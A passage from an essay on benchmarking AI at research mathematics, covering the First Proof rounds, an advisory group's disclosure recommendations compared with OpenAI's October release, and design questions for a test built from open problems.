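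Even if half of the 105 answers that passed review are worthless, the models solved about a quarter of the sample, while GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of Bloom's conjectures with a far larger budget. Most of the sampled conjectures were only a few months old, so hardly anyone had had time to try them. Mathematicians publish so many new conjectures that a random draw without age bands would be full of problems like these. AI would then look much stronger than it does on problems that have resisted real effort.

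### First Proof

The main alternative is to use problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. First Proof does this and has run three rounds in 2026.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research for the first round and encrypted the answers. Their proofs were at most five pages long. Anyone could work on the questions for a week before the answers came out on 13 February. The Sociable reports that the organisers' trials with GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced a confidently worded proof for every question, but only two were correct.

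OpenAI entered an unreleased model and at first thought six of its proofs were probably right. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) withdraws that claim for one proof and puts the number at five or more. For some problems, people picked the best of several attempts, and they also asked the model to expand proofs after experts commented. The organisers didn't mark the entries, so there is no official score. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and often couldn't tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

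Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues therefore ran the second round themselves, as described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). They gave four publicly available systems ten new problems, 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed. The best system was ProofCouncil, a program from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that makes several chatbots check each other's work. Nature credits it with six problems, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* says "six or seven".

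First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, held in October, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

| Round | Longest human proof | Best result | Cost for all ten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 5 pages | At least 5 of 10, by OpenAI's estimate | Unknown |
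| June | 8 pages | 6 or 7 of 10, ProofCouncil | $3,186, or $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone |
| October | 12 pages | 9 of 10, ProofCouncil | $1,888, or $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone |

Ten problems are too few to measure progress from one round to the next. A system with a steady 70% chance of solving each problem would solve nine or ten about 15% of the time. The fall in cost is more convincing evidence of progress.

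First Proof has advantages over a list of open problems because every problem can be solved and there is a human to compare with. In the second round, the contributors had to write down beforehand how hard their problem had been. Larry Guth of MIT had spent a third of his time on his problem for about two weeks, and no system made substantial progress on it. Another problem had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and one system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees.

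But these times come only from people who succeeded. Human contributors have a success rate of 100% on First Proof because the organisers accept only problems that the contributors have already solved. Lists of old open problems have the opposite bias because they include only problems that no one has solved. We therefore can't use either to estimate how often people succeed when they try.

The organisers also tested candidate problems on AI models before the second round and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from existing papers. That was sensible for their purpose, but a random sample of research questions would include some problems like these.

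The biggest drawback of First Proof is that someone has already solved its problems, so a correct answer adds little to mathematics beyond an occasional new proof. For the same reason, it can't test whether AI or a human solves a problem first. It is better than a list of open problems for finding out what a researcher can expect from today's AI, but an open list is the only way to find out who solves the next problem.

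First Proof used 30 referees to check 39 solutions. At that rate, the open test would need about 350 referees to check one model's attempts at 450 problems, so Lean would have to do most of the checking, with referees only for problems that are hard to state in it. The October round also gave negative marks for wrong answers, to give systems a reason to leave a problem blank. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry left some problems blank. Using the same rule in the open test would spare referees many bad proofs.

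### What companies should disclose

A test with registered attempts works only if companies take part. Otherwise, we have to rely on what they choose to publish. OpenAI asked several mathematicians to form an advisory board, but the mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Ravi Vakil, are unpaid and have no power over any company.

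AGMAI received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians and published its advice on 29 September 2026. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) covers how companies should write up, store and explain their results, and what they should disclose about each one. OpenAI's October release came a week later.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
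| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Published them for ten results |
| Publish at least a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for the same ten |
| Give the time and estimated cost of each result | Gave an average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total number of problems, about 4,000 |
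| Explain how it chose the problems | Left the origin of some unclear |
| Put the papers in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub page |
| Provide Lean proofs as far as possible | Provided complete ones for 42% of the results |

The figures for prompts and Lean proofs come from Leech and colleagues. OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice and is looking for a repository run by the mathematical community.

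This was much better than the August release, which didn't give the number of attempts, but it still falls well short of the advice. For example, an average cost doesn't show which results were cheap and which were very expensive.

Even a company that followed every recommendation would write its report after seeing the results and decide for itself which failed problems were "comparable". Wishful thinking could therefore bias even an honest report. Registering attempts beforehand removes most of that risk.

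AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI replied, in effect, that it would continue, because such tests help it improve its tools for scientists. According to The FAS Current, First Proof turned down offers to test internal models because its organisers wanted to inform mathematicians about systems they could use themselves. These models are harder to leave out of a race, because the system that solved Navier–Stokes was unreleased and a test without it would have missed the winner. The proposed design lets companies enter internal models as registered attempts if they disclose the same details as everyone else.

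### Could companies simply target the list?

AI companies could, and probably would, target the problems on a published list. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and a company that wanted a good headline could do the same for 450 published problems. This wouldn't be cheating, since the company would still have to solve open problems.

But heavy spending on the list would make AI look better on these problems than on others like them. The sealed half measures this effect. If AI solves 10% of the published problems in two years and 5% of the sealed ones, the extra five percentage points are the effect of publicity. Both halves come from the same random draw, so they shouldn't otherwise differ much. At the end, the organisers would have to search the literature equally hard for solutions to both, because people who solve a sealed problem won't know to report it.

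A completely secret list would avoid targeting but would be unfair to people. Mathematicians can't choose to work on the listed problems if they don't know which ones they are, and Bloom's website shows how much a public list can attract them. Publishing half the list would still attract mathematicians and would let the organisers measure the effect.

Some mathematicians object to such tests altogether. WAM, the United Arab Emirates' news agency, reports in *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) that an open letter raised concerns about AI companies using open problems as a benchmark. A published list might well lead people to set thousands of AI agents on a problem that someone is still working on for a thesis. Before the draw, the organisers could let people withdraw any problem they had posed in the last few years. People would tend to withdraw the problems they were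 close to solving, which would bias the youngest age band, so the organisers should at least publish the number withdrawn.

### Can anyone measure human effort?

The proposed test records the cost of AI attempts but has no equivalent measure for people. A mathematician may think about a problem on and off for ten years and never register an attempt. The hours a person needs also depend heavily on who is working. One problem in First Proof's second round took its contributors several days to solve, but a referee thought an expert who knew the right papers could have done it in a few hours.

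The organisers could pay specialists to work on each published problem for 40 hours without AI. This would take 18,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, it would cost $1.8 million, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes computing. Finding the specialists would be harder than paying them, because for many problems only a handful understand the statement, and fewer each year will want to work without AI.

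A smaller trial would be easier to staff but wouldn't settle much. If specialists tried 60 problems and solved three, their true success rate could be anywhere from 1% to 14%. And 40 hours is too short to test people whose best work takes years. I would use such a trial as a supplement and rely mainly on counting the problems people solve, with the three labels for credit.

### Would the list last?

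Mathematics benchmarks now become obsolete quickly. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, writes that a set of school-level problems from 2019 lasted about four years and its successor GSM8K just over two, and he doubts that many new ones will last longer than a year. The best system on First Proof has only one problem left to solve. Lists of open problems are harder, but AI and people settled 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures in about three months. At that pace, half the list would be settled in about six months.

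If AI finishes the list quickly, that matters less for a race than for an ordinary benchmark. Even if it took only a year, the organisers would know who was first, and the dates and labels would remain as a record. They could no longer use the list to compare later models, though, so they would need to draw a new one every year.

Each new draw would come from a pool that AI had already searched. The old problems left in it would be those that both people and AI had failed to solve, so survivor bias would begin to make AI look slower too. The organisers should therefore report each year's draw separately and never combine the draws into one trend.

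New problems are plentiful, since Jenne and colleagues found their 1,924 conjectures in less than five months of preprints. Old problems are in short supply, because a problem can join the over-50 band in 2028 only if mathematicians posed it in 1978 and it is still unsolved.
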